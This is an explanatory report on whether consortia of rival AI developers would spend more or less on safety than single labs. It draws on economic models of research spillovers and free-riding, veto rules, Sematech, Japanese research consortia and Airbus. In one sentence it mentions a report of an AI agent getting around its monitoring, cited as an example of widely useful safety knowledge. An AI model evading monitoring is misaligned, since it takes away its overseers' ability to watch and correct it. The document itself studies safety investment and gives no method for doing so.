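# Do multi-firm AI consortia invest more or less in safety than single labs?

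## What is being compared, and what counts as safety investment

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They compete for customers, staff and chips, and each decides for itself how much effort to put into making its systems safe. Some plans would have these rivals follow common safety rules or pool part of their safety research, while others would have companies or whole states build a frontier system together. Developers could take more care if they no longer feared a rival overtaking them, but joint bodies may move slowly, and each member may leave the safety work to the others.

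No large consortium of rival labs has built a frontier model, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from consortia in other industries, economic models, and what AI companies have done alone and together. People who disagree about this evidence are often comparing different things, so the terms need careful definition.

A consortium is a group of firms or states that pool money, staff or decisions for a shared purpose but remain independent. A single lab is one company, usually with rivals, that decides by itself how to divide its resources between capability (what its systems can do) and safety. Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time that a developer spends, and the delay it accepts, to lower the chance that an AI system causes serious harm.

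Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count testing and research among the costs of careful development. They also include the willingness to abandon a project or delay a release, which could mean losing a first-mover advantage. Delay may well be the largest of these costs. They concede, however, that first movers do not always have an advantage. Where they have none, developers gain little by rushing and are under less pressure to cut corners.

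### Four kinds of consortium

Members of a research joint venture share research costs and results but still compete in the product market. The best-studied example is Sematech, which American chipmakers founded in 1987. According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), Sematech's by-laws barred it from selling chips, and it did not limit what members spent on research outside the venture. A safety venture organized this way could produce useful tests and methods, but each lab would still be free to develop AI as fast as it liked.

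In a shared production company, the partners make and sell a product together, so they also share its profits and its delays. Such companies seem to be much rarer than research joint ventures. American firms formed 575 research joint ventures from 1985 through 1994, according to *Collaborative R&D* in Issues in Science and Technology. Justice Department filings showed only three joint production ventures after Congress extended legal protection to them in 1993. The two counts cover different periods, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that rivals find it far easier to do research together than to make and sell a product together.

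A treaty project has states as members, and its large decisions go through governments. The usual model is ITER, the international fusion reactor project. A standards or inspection body writes rules or checks whether others follow them, but builds nothing itself. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is closest to this kind of body. It commits the companies to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that it does not limit how fast they develop.

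A joint development project is a consortium that builds the frontier model itself. It could be a production company or a treaty project, and some plans combine it with other bodies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) covers four institutions: national regulation, an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a treaty modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a US-led partnership of allied states and companies that would build the model. The inspectorate could succeed while the partnership failed, or vice versa, so a verdict on "consortia" in general would be of little use.

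American competition law also treats these forms of cooperation differently, and is most lenient toward those that do least to slow AI development. Under the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (U.S. Congress, 1993), courts must judge joint research, joint production and standards-writing by whether they are reasonable, rather than treat them as automatically illegal. But the Act's definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict a member's other research, along with exchanges of cost and price information that the venture does not need. Building a safety test with rivals probably falls well within the definition, while an agreement among rivals to slow their own capability research probably falls outside it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees a considerable risk that a court would condemn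 a contract to pause development as a restriction of output.

### Compared with what?

"More safety than single labs" can mean more than several rival labs would provide. Most advocates have this comparison in mind because of racing, in which firms develop faster than they would jointly choose because each gains by arriving before its rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies that put a lot into reducing risk may lose ground to companies that put speed first. But competition can also increase safety investment. Using a model of AI supply chains, Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition generally pushes the firms that build products on a language model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the model's provider may invest too little. Those firms sell to customers who care about safety,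 but it is much less clear whether customers could recognise a lower risk of catastrophe and would pay for it.

The comparison changes if the alternative is one lab with no rivals, because such a lab has nobody to race and cannot wait for others to do the safety research. A consortium cannot improve on either point, and its members must also agree with each other. However, Askell and colleagues expect that a company able to keep all competitors out would still have some market incentive to develop responsibly, but a weaker one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence, adds that competitors scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety work to look responsible. A sole developer loses that pressure, and its internal teams may still race one another.

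Most real proposals fit neither picture, because the consortium would still have outside rivals. A merged Western project would face China. Pooled computing power might lengthen its lead and let it slow down later, but Forethought also gives reasons to doubt this. China might speed up in response, and a central project would probably be more bureaucratic. Forethought's later essay, *An international project to develop AGI*, attributes most of the gains to the project having a monopoly on development, in law or in practice, and stopping the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. A partial consortium may therefore get much less than a proportional share of the benefit. In Gan's model of three racing labs, when one lab slows to the pace that would suit them all, the others slow only part of the way.

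### Four ways to measure safety investment

A consortium can look better or worse than single labs on safety depending on whether the measure is total spending, share of budget, timing or results per dollar. Suppose two labs each have a research budget of $1,000, spend $100 of it on safety, and use $40 of that to build the same test. If they form a consortium, pay for the test once, and move the $40 they save into capability research, their total safety spending falls from $200 to $160, and the safety share of their budgets falls from 10 to 8 percent. The amount of distinct safety work stays at $160, so results per dollar rise by a quarter. But if the members spend a year arguing over the design, the test may not be ready until after the model it was meant for, which would make the consortium worse on timing.

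Lower research spending by a consortium's members may reflect less duplicated work or less effort. Irwin and Klenow set out two hypotheses about Sematech. Under "commitment", members bind one another to spend more on research with large spillovers, meaning benefits that reach other firms without payment. Under "sharing", members stop duplicating one another's work and can spend less for the same knowledge. Irwin and Klenow found that members had cut their research spending relative to other chipmakers, and took this as support for sharing. The National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003) disputes that reading. Spending figures alone can't show whether members reduced duplication or effort, which would require a record of what the research produced.

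When budgets grow, the share and the amount devoted to safety can also change at different rates. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a lab's computing power doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent for safety is twice as much computing power after half a year. Public commitments use both measures. Gan cites a call by Bengio and co-authors for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, which is a share. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to then, spread over four years. That is a fixed amount, so it shrinks as a share of OpenAI's computing power whenever the company buys more chips.

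Timing matters because safety knowledge that arrives early protects every later, more dangerous model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic study of two firms that may pause, uses as its measure the distance between the most advanced firm's capability and a rising safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional readiness. On that measure, a lab can improve its position by slowing its capability growth, without spending more on safety.

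Results per dollar are the hardest to observe. Returns probably diminish. Gan's racing model, for example, assumes that a lab that quadruples its safety share learns only one and a half times as fast. It is also hard to decide what belongs in the safety budget. Outsiders can detect and count computing power, but they have more trouble telling safety research from capability research, and genuine safety work can make a model more capable. A consortium's large reported safety budget may therefore partly reflect how it labels its projects.

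### Free-riding and the other channels

A consortium can change safety investment through free-riding, information sharing, decision speed and veto points.

Free-riding means contributing less than one's share because others' contributions bring the benefit anyway. Suppose a safety project costs 10 and is worth 6 to each of five firms. A firm that pays for it alone loses 4, so none does. The project is worth 30 to the five together, though, and if each pays 2, each gains 4. But if one firm pays nothing and the other four pay 2.5 each, those four gain 3.5 each and the firm that paid nothing gains 6. If every firm holds back for that reason, the project is never built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* calls this the "non-production" form of the problem, in which there is no free-riding to observe because there is no shared benefit to take. A lack of visible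 free-riding in AI safety is therefore weak evidence that the labs have solved the problem.

A consortium helps here only if its rules are binding. It can set a minimum contribution, which Irwin and Klenow consider necessary wherever members share research but can still do their own. Or it can start the project only when all five firms have paid. Each firm then gains 4 if it pays and nothing if it doesn't, so it pays. A single company that owned all five businesses would need neither rule, because it would weigh the total benefit of 30 against the cost of 10 and go ahead.

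Small groups can cooperate more easily. The encyclopedia quotes Hume's example that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot, and frontier AI has only a handful of developers. But labs can agree to pay into a fund more easily than they can agree to restraint. Paying 2 for a joint test loses a lab only that amount, while a lab that delays a model for three months may lose its lead. Agreements among members also don't cover harm to everyone else, and much of the harm AI systems could do would fall on these outsiders. If the project cost 40 and would also spare the public harm worth 100, the five firms would still turn it down, since it is worth only 30 to them.

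Information sharing lets other labs benefit from work that one lab has already done. Felstead lists incident and near-miss reports, alignment methods and evaluation metrics among the things labs could exchange. Sharing avoids duplicate work and warns other labs of failures, but safety methods that also improve capability will speed members up. Sharing can also make firms wait for each other. In the two-firm model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a first-mover advantage can push both firms to release too early, but when one firm's release reveals a lot about whether the other's system is safe, each may hold back to learn from its rival's release.

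Decision speed is how quickly an organization can act on what it knows. Launching a new model slowly can lower risk if researchers use the extra months to learn something, but responding slowly to a warning raises risk. Delay caused by gridlock does not count as safety investment, since nobody accepted it for the sake of safety. A developer who slows down also spends longer running systems that are already dangerous.

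### Two kinds of veto

A veto point is a person, body or member whose refusal stops a decision. Its effect on safety depends on which decision it stops. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) uses a mathematical model of reviewers who make honest mistakes to compare organisations in which every reviewer must approve a project with those in which any one may approve it. Requiring everyone's approval lets fewer bad projects through but rejects more good ones.

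With five reviewers who judge independently, and who each approve a sound proposal 80 percent of the time and an unsound one 30 percent of the time, the results are lopsided:

| Rule | Sound proposal passes | Unsound proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| All five must approve | 33% | 0.2% |
| Any one may approve | 99.97% | 83% |

Requiring unanimity to train a more powerful model is a strong protection, because a single veto can stop a run. This prevents nearly every reckless run, but also many harmless ones. The same rule works against safety when the proposal is to halt training or pay for a safety project, because it blocks two out of three halts or projects that ought to happen. A charter that requires unanimity for everything lets each member block training runs, but also halts and safety spending.

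The bottom row also describes five separate labs. Each may approve its own training run, so a dangerous system gets built if any one of them misjudges it. If all five formed a consortium, the top row could apply instead, but only if nobody outside it can build the same system. Real members have interests as well as imperfect judgment. A member whose products are ahead has a reason to vote against a halt, whatever it thinks of the danger.

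### What an older case can tell

The historical cases are analogies. Sematech's members wanted better chip factories, and failure would have cost them money without endangering the public. A case is more informative the more it resembles frontier AI in the ways that most affect the result: the members remain rivals, they have to give up something they value to improve safety, and outsiders bear much of the harm. The comparison also requires some indication of what the members would have done without the consortium.

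That last requirement is hard to meet even with good data. Irwin and Klenow compared Sematech's members with chipmakers that had not joined. They acknowledged that the consortium may have changed the outsiders' behaviour too, and that members may have differed from the start because firms chose whether to join. If only the most cautious labs joined an AI consortium, its members would appear more careful than outsiders in any such comparison, even if joining had not changed how careful they were.

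The pace of the industry also matters. Both of Gan's papers use a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months if development runs at full speed. A body that spent two years from the start of that period agreeing on its first budget would begin work six months after the period ended, though the same delay might have been acceptable in an older industry.

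## Sematech and other research consortia: what happened to members' research spending

Rivals that pool their research may spend less because they can stop duplicating one another's work. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) uses a model to show that they may also spend more, depending on how much of each firm's research leaks to its rival. The model concerns production costs, not safety, but it helps interpret the evidence from real consortia, much of which comes from American chipmakers and from Japan.

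### A model of two rivals

Two firms make the same product. Each first chooses an amount of research, x, which cuts its own cost per unit by x dollars. A fraction b of that saving reaches the rival for free, so firm 1's unit cost falls by x₁ + bx₂. The fraction ranges from 0, where the rival gains nothing, to 1, where it gains as much as the firm that paid for the research. Research costs gx²/2, where g sets how expensive research is, so each further dollar of savings costs more than the last.

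The firms then compete for sales. The demand slope is 1, meaning the price falls by a dollar for each extra unit they sell in total. The demand margin, m, is the highest price any buyer would pay minus the unit cost before research.

It is easiest to work backwards from the sales stage. Each firm picks the output that earns it the most, given the other's output. For firm 1 that is

q₁ = (m + x₁ + bx₂ − q₂) / 2

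and firm 2 has the same equation with the subscripts swapped. Solving the two together gives

q₁ = [m + (2 − b)x₁ + (2b − 1)x₂] / 3

and firm 1's profit, before it pays for research, is q₁². The x₂ term is the effect of the rival's research on firm 1. That research makes the rival a cheaper competitor, which hurts firm 1, but it also leaks savings to firm 1. The harm outweighs the benefit when b is below one half, and the benefit outweighs the harm when b is above it.

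If the firms decide on research separately, each adds research until the last unit costs as much as it earns. One more unit of x₁ raises q₁ by (2 − b)/3, which raises q₁² by 2q₁(2 − b)/3, and it costs gx₁. The firms are identical, so both choose the same x and produce [m + (1 + b)x]/3 each. Setting the gain equal to the cost at that output gives

x (apart) = m(2 − b) / [4.5g − (2 − b)(1 + b)]

Now suppose the firms set their research together to maximise combined profit, but still compete for sales. Firm 1's research now also counts for its effect on firm 2's output, which is (2b − 1)/3 per unit. The two effects add up to (1 + b)/3, which takes the place of (2 − b)/3:

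x (together) = m(1 + b) / [4.5g − (1 + b)²]

Firms do more research when they give each unit of it more weight. Cooperation therefore raises research when 1 + b is greater than 2 − b, which happens when b is greater than one half.

The table below gives the amount of research each firm does when the demand margin is 10 and the research cost parameter is 2. The last column comes from a third version of the model, in which the two firms also set their output together, as a merged company would.

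| Spillover b | Apart | Research together, sales apart | Research and sales together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

When spillovers are low (b = 0.2), research is profitable partly because it takes sales from the rival, so partners agree to do less of it. When spillovers are high (b = 0.8), firms on their own hold back because the rival gets most of the benefit free, so partners agree to do more. Cooperation raises profit per firm in both cases, from 12.3 to 13.2 with low spillovers and from 16.2 to 17.4 with high ones. Firms therefore have a reason to join a research consortium whether it will increase or reduce research, and an outsider can infer very little from their eagerness to join about which it will do.

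Partners that share research and also stop competing for sales do more research than partners that only share research, because they keep more of the gains that competition would have passed on to customers. But when b is 0.4 or less, firms that don't cooperate at all do the most research. In an erratum to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected a reversed inequality that had made full cooperation look better than it was.

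### Which safety work spills over

According to the erratum, b is also larger for generic, early-stage research, which is harder to keep private than applied development, and for standardised products, because results spread more easily. It also depends on how the firms organise their cooperation, and reaches 1 when they share everything, for example in a joint laboratory.

By these criteria, much AI safety work probably has high spillovers. A method for testing whether a model will help someone build a weapon, or a report on how an AI agent got around its monitoring, is useful to every lab that reads about it. Labs deciding alone would tend to do too little of this work. Tuning one model's refusals or guarding one company's servers helps rivals much less, and a consortium has no obvious reason to increase that kind of work.

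The model also predicts that labs that set all their research budgets jointly would do less capability research and more generic safety work, if most capability research has low spillovers and earns money by winning customers from rivals. But new training techniques also spread to rivals, and if enough of that happens, cooperation would speed up capability research as well. American competition law might also stop labs from setting capability budgets jointly.

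A consortium that shares results also raises b, and it then matters a great deal who sets the budgets. With b = 1 in the formulas above, firms that share everything each do 4.0 of research if they set their budgets jointly, but only 1.4 if each chooses its own contribution, which is less than anywhere in the table. Useful knowledge falls by less than research does, because no firm repeats another's work. Each firm's costs fall by 2.9, compared with 3.2 for separate firms at b = 0.2. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reports that in a wider family of models, too, joint ventures produce the most usable research when members commit to funding it together, and the least when each member decides its own contribution. A pact among AI labs to publish all their safety findings, with no agreement on budgets, would be of the second kind.

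The model fits safety badly in several respects. In the model, research lowers production costs, so the firms and their customers get the whole benefit. Even then, every private outcome involves less research than would be best for society. Much of the benefit of safety research goes to outsiders, whom labs maximising joint profit would still ignore, so cooperation could double safety research and still leave far too little of it.

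The model also leaves out the harm that an accident at one lab could do to the others. If an accident brought strict regulation or a loss of trust to all the labs, each would gain from its rivals' precautions even when it learned nothing from them. Cooperation could then raise safety work at spillovers well below one half. The model leaves out racing too. Its firms choose their research once and none gains by finishing first, whereas models of AI firms usually centre on a race.

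### How Sematech worked

In the mid-1980s American chipmakers were losing sales to Japanese firms that ran better factories. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that Japanese plants got 98 percent of their silicon wafers through the production line, while American plants got 80 to 90 percent through. Fourteen rival American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, joined Sematech to close the gap. The Defense Department matched their payments with up to $100 million a year, and Moore put the public total at about $850 million.

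Sematech's rules addressed free-riding fairly directly by requiring each member to pay 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, according to Irwin and Klenow. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical employees at Sematech's site in Austin, Texas, for stays of six to 30 months. Several executives thought technology spread most easily through this kind of personal contact.

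Members also got the results first. Initially, a supplier that developed a machine with Sematech's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and only members could license Sematech's know-how for the first two years. Non-members and suppliers objected to the one-year rule, and Sematech suspended it in late 1991. Members kept the right to get new machines first, which put them six to nine months ahead of non-members.

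A safety consortium could hardly recruit members by keeping its safety methods from outsiders for a year. That would give outsiders a reason to join, but it would also leave their AI systems more dangerous for that year. The consortium would need to offer some other incentive, such as public money or access to government business.

The dues favoured large firms. A company with $50 million in sales owed 2 percent of its sales, while one with $3 billion owed half a percent. Cypress Semiconductor and other smaller chipmakers said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. Sematech also excluded foreign firms, and turned away Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988. Moore considered it one of Sematech's disappointments that essentially no new American company joined later, although the number of chipmakers grew rapidly.

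Sematech took years to settle on its purpose. The founders planned two production lines, one using memory-chip technology from IBM and the other using memory-chip technology from AT&T. Moore recalled that some members expected to receive next-generation technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. He also recalled that the consortium at first lacked a full-time leader. It spent heavily on the lines and made little progress. Moore said this slow start was why the members sought public money beyond the planned five years. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, likewise concluded that the original aims had proved hard to achieve.

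Around 1990 Sematech began shifting its spending to the companies that build chipmaking machines. Projects with these suppliers accounted for less than $30 million in 1989 but about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991. Sematech's purchases of equipment for its own lines fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990. Members probably found the new purpose easier to agree on, because they bought from many of the same suppliers and could all gain from better machines without revealing the production methods they competed on. But GAO's *Federal Research* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found two projects with major suppliers behind schedule.

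LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving Sematech, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that Sematech had drifted from developing processes for advanced chips to giving cash to equipment companies. Any member could leave on two years' notice, so a firm that disagreed with the strategy could take its money elsewhere. That right probably made joining less risky, but it also limited Sematech's ability to commit members to research they did not want.

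Sematech also favoured short-term work. About 80 percent of its research money went to projects meant to give usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, an article that draws lessons from older consortia. The National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) describes a tension between long-term research and members' desire for quick commercial returns at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an earlier American consortium that began in 1982.

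AI labs could well follow the same path. They might easily agree on shared test software or better security hardware, which each lab can use immediately without disclosing how it trains its models. It is harder to get members to fund research on controlling systems that do not yet exist, even though the results might matter more and spill over more widely.

### Did members spend less?

Irwin and Klenow used data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 American firms, six of which belonged to Sematech. They calculated each firm's research spending as a percentage of sales for each year. They then estimated how much membership changed that percentage, allowing for the firm's usual level, its age, its spending the year before and industry-wide conditions that year.

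Before 1988, the firms that would join Sematech spent an unadjusted average of 10.5 percent of sales on research, and other firms spent 7.4 percent. From 1988 on, the averages were 11.4 and 11.3 percent. Members' research spending therefore grew as a share of sales, but much less than other firms' did. The "cut" that Irwin and Klenow report is a fall relative to what members would otherwise have spent. Part of the difference in growth may come from a change in the mix of firms. New companies often spend a lot on research before they have many sales, so the estimate has to allow for each firm's age and usual level of research spending.

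Irwin and Klenow's two hypotheses limit how much members' research spending should change. Under "commitment", Sematech adds research, so members' spending could rise by up to 1 percent of sales, the amount of the dues. Under "sharing", it replaces research, and the size of the fall in spending depends on how much it replaces. Suppose 14 equal members each pay 1 percent of sales and the government matches their dues. The joint budget is then 28 percent of one member's sales. If each dollar of it replaces a fraction θ of a dollar of each member's own research, each member can cut that research by 28θ percent of sales. After adding back the dues, its total spending falls by 28θ − 1 percent of sales.

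In their main estimates, Irwin and Klenow found that members' research spending fell by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. They applied a rough middle figure of 1.4 percent to the $20.7 billion that members in the sample sold in 1991, which gives a fall of about $300 million a year. By their formula, θ was therefore about 0.09, meaning that each dollar of Sematech's budget replaced about nine cents of research at each of the 14 members, or $1.20 in all. Members did well because the government had paid half of that dollar, but the saving from sharing itself looks modest.

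Even Irwin and Klenow's own figures leave the size of the fall quite uncertain. One of their main estimates is a fall of 1.3 percent of sales with a standard error of 0.49, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 percent, or roughly $70 million to $470 million a year. They also asked all 14 current and past members, but only five replied. Three said that Sematech had not changed their total research spending, and two said that greater efficiency had let them spend less.

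Flamm and Wang went back to the same data and found serious errors. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results, presenting research relative to assets as research relative to sales, and vice versa. One of the true sales estimates, which counts every firm equally, showed a fall of 1.04 percentage points but should have been 0.01. With these errors corrected, the fall in research as a share of sales over the full period appears only in the estimate that gives larger firms more weight, at 1.5 points.

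The comparison group was also a problem. Only 11 of the 71 firms made a broad range of chips, and all six members were among them. Another 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors. When Flamm and Wang kept only the broad chipmakers, most estimates still showed a fall in research spending, but the sample was so small that they could not rule out that membership had no effect. They then added 46 firms and five more years of data to get a clearer answer, but the results became less stable. Among broad chipmakers in the longer sample, membership raised research spending by 1.2 percent of sales if every firm counted equally, and lowered it by 2.3 percent if larger firms counted for more.

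Flamm and Wang concluded that Sematech seems to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat, as far as such estimates can be believed. In his talk in *The U.S. Experience*, Flamm put the difference between members and non-members at about zero. A small reduction therefore looks more likely than an increase, but the $300 million figure is much too precise for the evidence behind it.

### What a fall would mean

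Flamm and Wang's other criticism is that a fall in members' research spending need not mean less duplication. This matters more for AI, because better spending data would not resolve it. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, partners also cut their research when spillovers are low, and each then ends up knowing less. When the spillover rate b is 0.2, for example, cooperation lowers each firm's cost savings from 3.2 to 1.9.

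Sharing can even raise research spending. Irwin and Klenow assumed, as they acknowledged, that joint research simply replaces a firm's own, but it may also make further projects worthwhile. Flamm and Wang give an example of two companies that need the same preliminary work before either can start its own project. The preliminary work costs 6, and each company's project costs 3 and would earn 8. Alone, a company would spend 9 to earn 8, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends 6 to earn 8, and total research spending rises from zero to 12. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, a later paper that models firms running joint and separate research side by side, also finds that the two reinforce each other.

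A shared facility for safety testing could raise one lab's safety budget and lower another's. Building a secure facility for testing dangerous capabilities might cost more than a small lab would spend alone. Once a consortium had built one, the small lab might hire staff to run its own tests there and so spend more on safety. A large lab that had been planning its own facility would cancel it and spend less. Both changes would be improvements.

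In *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, Link, Teece and Finan (1996) calculated members' rate of return on a sample of projects that Sematech had finished by April 1993. They concluded that Sematech had advanced important technologies that would not have been worth the cost outside a joint arrangement. This conclusion fits the commitment hypothesis better than the sharing hypothesis, and suggests that Sematech paid for at least some work that no member would have done alone.

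However, the companies had never consistently tracked these benefits, so the estimate relies on managers' guesses. Benefits that managers declined to estimate were counted as zero, so the estimated return is probably too low. Link and colleagues also didn't measure changes in members' own research budgets. Their finding is consistent with a fall in total spending if Sematech added some projects and replaced others.

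Members' later behaviour is firmer evidence. After public funding ended in 1996, the companies kept paying for Sematech at levels above their earlier contributions. Flamm and Wang conclude that a substantial share of members must have found it worth the money, which they regard as the only certain thing about Sematech. These payments don't measure the public's return, and they came after Sematech had given up its original plan and three members had left. Companies might also keep paying for a safety consortium merely because membership looked good to customers and regulators.

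The companies might not have started the project without the government. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who moderated the National Research Council's discussion, thought it unlikely that they would have. He believed public participation gave the project urgency and made most companies feel they could not risk being left out.

### When Japanese consortia produced more

Studying one consortium cannot show which features matter. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) studied Japanese consortia that companies formed with some government involvement between 1980 and 1992, and had usable company data for about 145 of them. They looked at research results more than spending. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to patent classes, and Branstetter and Sakakibara counted members' patents in those classes before, during and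 after the project. They compared members with similar companies that had not taken part, and adjusted for research budgets and earlier strength in the field.

Members' patenting rose more than that of the other companies. In the most careful comparison, which follows the same firms over time, the gain was only about 5 percent in U.S. patents. Firms tend to file abroad only for their more promising ideas, so U.S. patents are a rough check on quality.

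The timing of the gain suggests one way members can undermine sharing. Their lead over non-members shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when many of the projects were finishing, and then grew again. Many consortia owned the patents from their joint research. A company could keep the rights to a useful idea by waiting to file until the project ended, and Branstetter and Sakakibara think many did. The later growth might also mean firms were building on what they had learned. An AI lab that found a safety method with commercial value would face the same temptation to keep it secret until the lab could claim it as its own.

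The study then compares consortia with one another. To measure potential spillovers, Branstetter and Sakakibara scored the similarity of members' patent portfolios from 0 to 1, reasoning that firms working on the same technologies have the most to learn from each other. To measure rivalry, they counted how often members competed with each other across 591 narrowly defined product markets. For some consortia, they also had a survey that asked research managers how basic or applied the work was.

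| Feature of the consortium | Association with members' patenting |
|---|---|
| Members work on similar technologies | Higher, in every version of the analysis |
| Research is more basic | Higher |
| Members sell in the same markets | Lower in some versions, no clear effect in others |
| Research is more centralised | No clear effect |
| Larger budget | Small or no effect |

The result for similar technologies is the most solid. It held even when Branstetter and Sakakibara compared the same company across different consortia and different companies within the same consortium. In one version of the analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity was associated with about 14 percent more American patents. The result for basic research rests on a much smaller sample and on managers' opinions, but the association is strong. When a consortium's research was one standard deviation more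 basic, its members' patenting rose by about a third more.

The results on similarity and basic research agree with the theory and are encouraging for joint work on basic safety methods. Frontier labs build broadly similar systems, so each can use much of what the others discover. But patents are an imperfect guide to safety research, because much of the best work would consist of warnings, measurements and negative results that nobody patents.

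The weak effect of budgets suggests that spending more on a badly designed consortium does little good, although it may also reflect poor data. Branstetter and Sakakibara knew each consortium's total budget but usually had to assume that members shared it equally. The figures also missed some related spending, because companies said in interviews that they often ran a parallel research programme of their own when a technology looked commercially promising. If AI labs did the same, they would keep duplicating the safety work that makes products more attractive, such as research on reliability. A consortium would save little on that work and would contribute mainly by doing safety work that earns no member any revenue.

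Rivalry among members is the bigger concern. In theory, firms that compete in the same markets have less to gain from joint research, because each improvement also strengthens their competitors and the benefit goes to customers through lower prices. The Japanese evidence for this is weak, and in the survey sample the estimate even changes sign, though it is too imprecise to mean much. But the Japanese consortia are not a strong test of the theory, because they often brought together companies that did not compete with one another. A consortium of frontier AI labs would consist almost entirely of direct competitors.

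## Airbus: partners who shared production and later merged into one company

Unlike Sematech's members, who shared research but sold their own chips, Airbus's partners shared a product, so they had to settle every dispute over cost, design and location before an airliner could leave the factory. French and German manufacturers founded the consortium in December 1970, CASA of Spain joined in 1972, and British Aerospace, later BAE Systems, joined in 1979. According to the academic history *Introduction. Birth and Affirmation of the Airbus Group (1960s-1980s)*, Airbus was the first successful international programme of its kind in which no industrial partner dominated. In 2001 the partners merged their Airbus businesses into one company, so Airbus can be compared as a consortium and as a single firm.

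### A consortium that bought from its owners

The partners used a French legal form called a groupement d'intérêt économique (GIE). The company profile *G.I.E. Airbus Industrie* describes it as a partnership with unlimited liability that wine growers and building contractors also used. From 1979 the French and German partners each held 37.9 percent, British Aerospace held 20 percent and CASA held 4.2 percent.

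The partners kept their own factories and engineers. In the late 1990s, the consortium itself employed only about 2,200 people, mostly in management, sales and customer support, while the partners employed nearly 30,000 on Airbus work, according to a profile by FlightGlobal, an aviation news site. British Aerospace, for example, made the wings and sold them to the consortium at a fixed price in dollars. Each partner also received a share of the consortium's "commercial profit", its revenue from aircraft sales minus its payments to suppliers, including the partners.

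This arrangement gave partners a reason to hide their costs. Suppose British Aerospace found a way to make its wings for $10 million less. If it kept quiet, it kept the whole $10 million. If it told the others and they negotiated the price down by that amount, the consortium's profit rose by $10 million and British Aerospace received its 20 percent share, $2 million. CASA, with its smaller stake, would have received only $420,000 for disclosing the same saving.

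The centre therefore knew what it paid for a wing but not what the wing cost to make. Partners had no duty to disclose their profits from Airbus, and they used four currencies and several accounting standards. They admitted to FlightGlobal that an exact profit figure for the whole operation was almost impossible to calculate. A Boeing executive quoted in *G.I.E. Airbus Industrie* said the partners weren't just hiding the numbers but didn't know them.

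One advantage of fixed prices was that a partner that overspent on its own section paid for the overrun. But fixed prices work best when the buyer can check what it receives, as Airbus could by seeing whether a wing fitted. If an AI lab supplied safety research to a joint project at an agreed price, the other members would find it much harder to tell whether the lab had worked efficiently or simply done less work. Any consortium whose members contribute in kind, as ITER's largely do, would have the same difficulty.

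### The power to start and the power to stop

A supervisory board of seven made the large decisions, including whether to launch an aircraft and how to divide the work among the partners. It consisted of a chairman, the heads of the four partner companies, and Airbus's chief executive and financial controller.

Accounts conflict on whether a single partner could block Airbus decisions. An official quoted in *G.I.E. Airbus Industrie* said that nothing could happen on Concorde, the Franco-British supersonic airliner, without unanimous agreement, but "with the Airbus, they all had to be unanimous to stop us." According to a report on vLex, however, the European Commission found in 2000 that BAE's 20 percent stake let it veto all strategic decisions. Both may be right if the official meant programmes already under way and the Commission meant new commitments.

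Such a rule suits an airliner project, because partners who have spent billions need to know that one of them can't cancel it halfway. It would be dangerous in a joint AI project, because a single member could block a halt to training.

### Launching the A380

The consortium's largest launch decision was for the A380, a double-deck airliner for 555 passengers, which Airbus called the A3XX until the end of 2000. On 1 May 1996, Airbus set up a division to plan it, according to Airbus' *Record breakers (1993-2000)*. In late 1999, the supervisory board approved a limited "pre-commercial launch" to test airlines' interest. Julian Moxon of Flight International reported that a full commercial launch would follow in the first half of 2000.

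The partners planned to discuss that step on 26 May 2000 but cancelled the meeting because they had not agreed where to assemble the aircraft. Toulouse, in France, was almost certain to be chosen, but the German side wanted concessions in return, including the transfer of assembly of the A320, a smaller airliner, to Hamburg. Moxon and Lewis reported that the partners were meanwhile spending about $42 million a month developing an aircraft they had not yet agreed to offer for sale.

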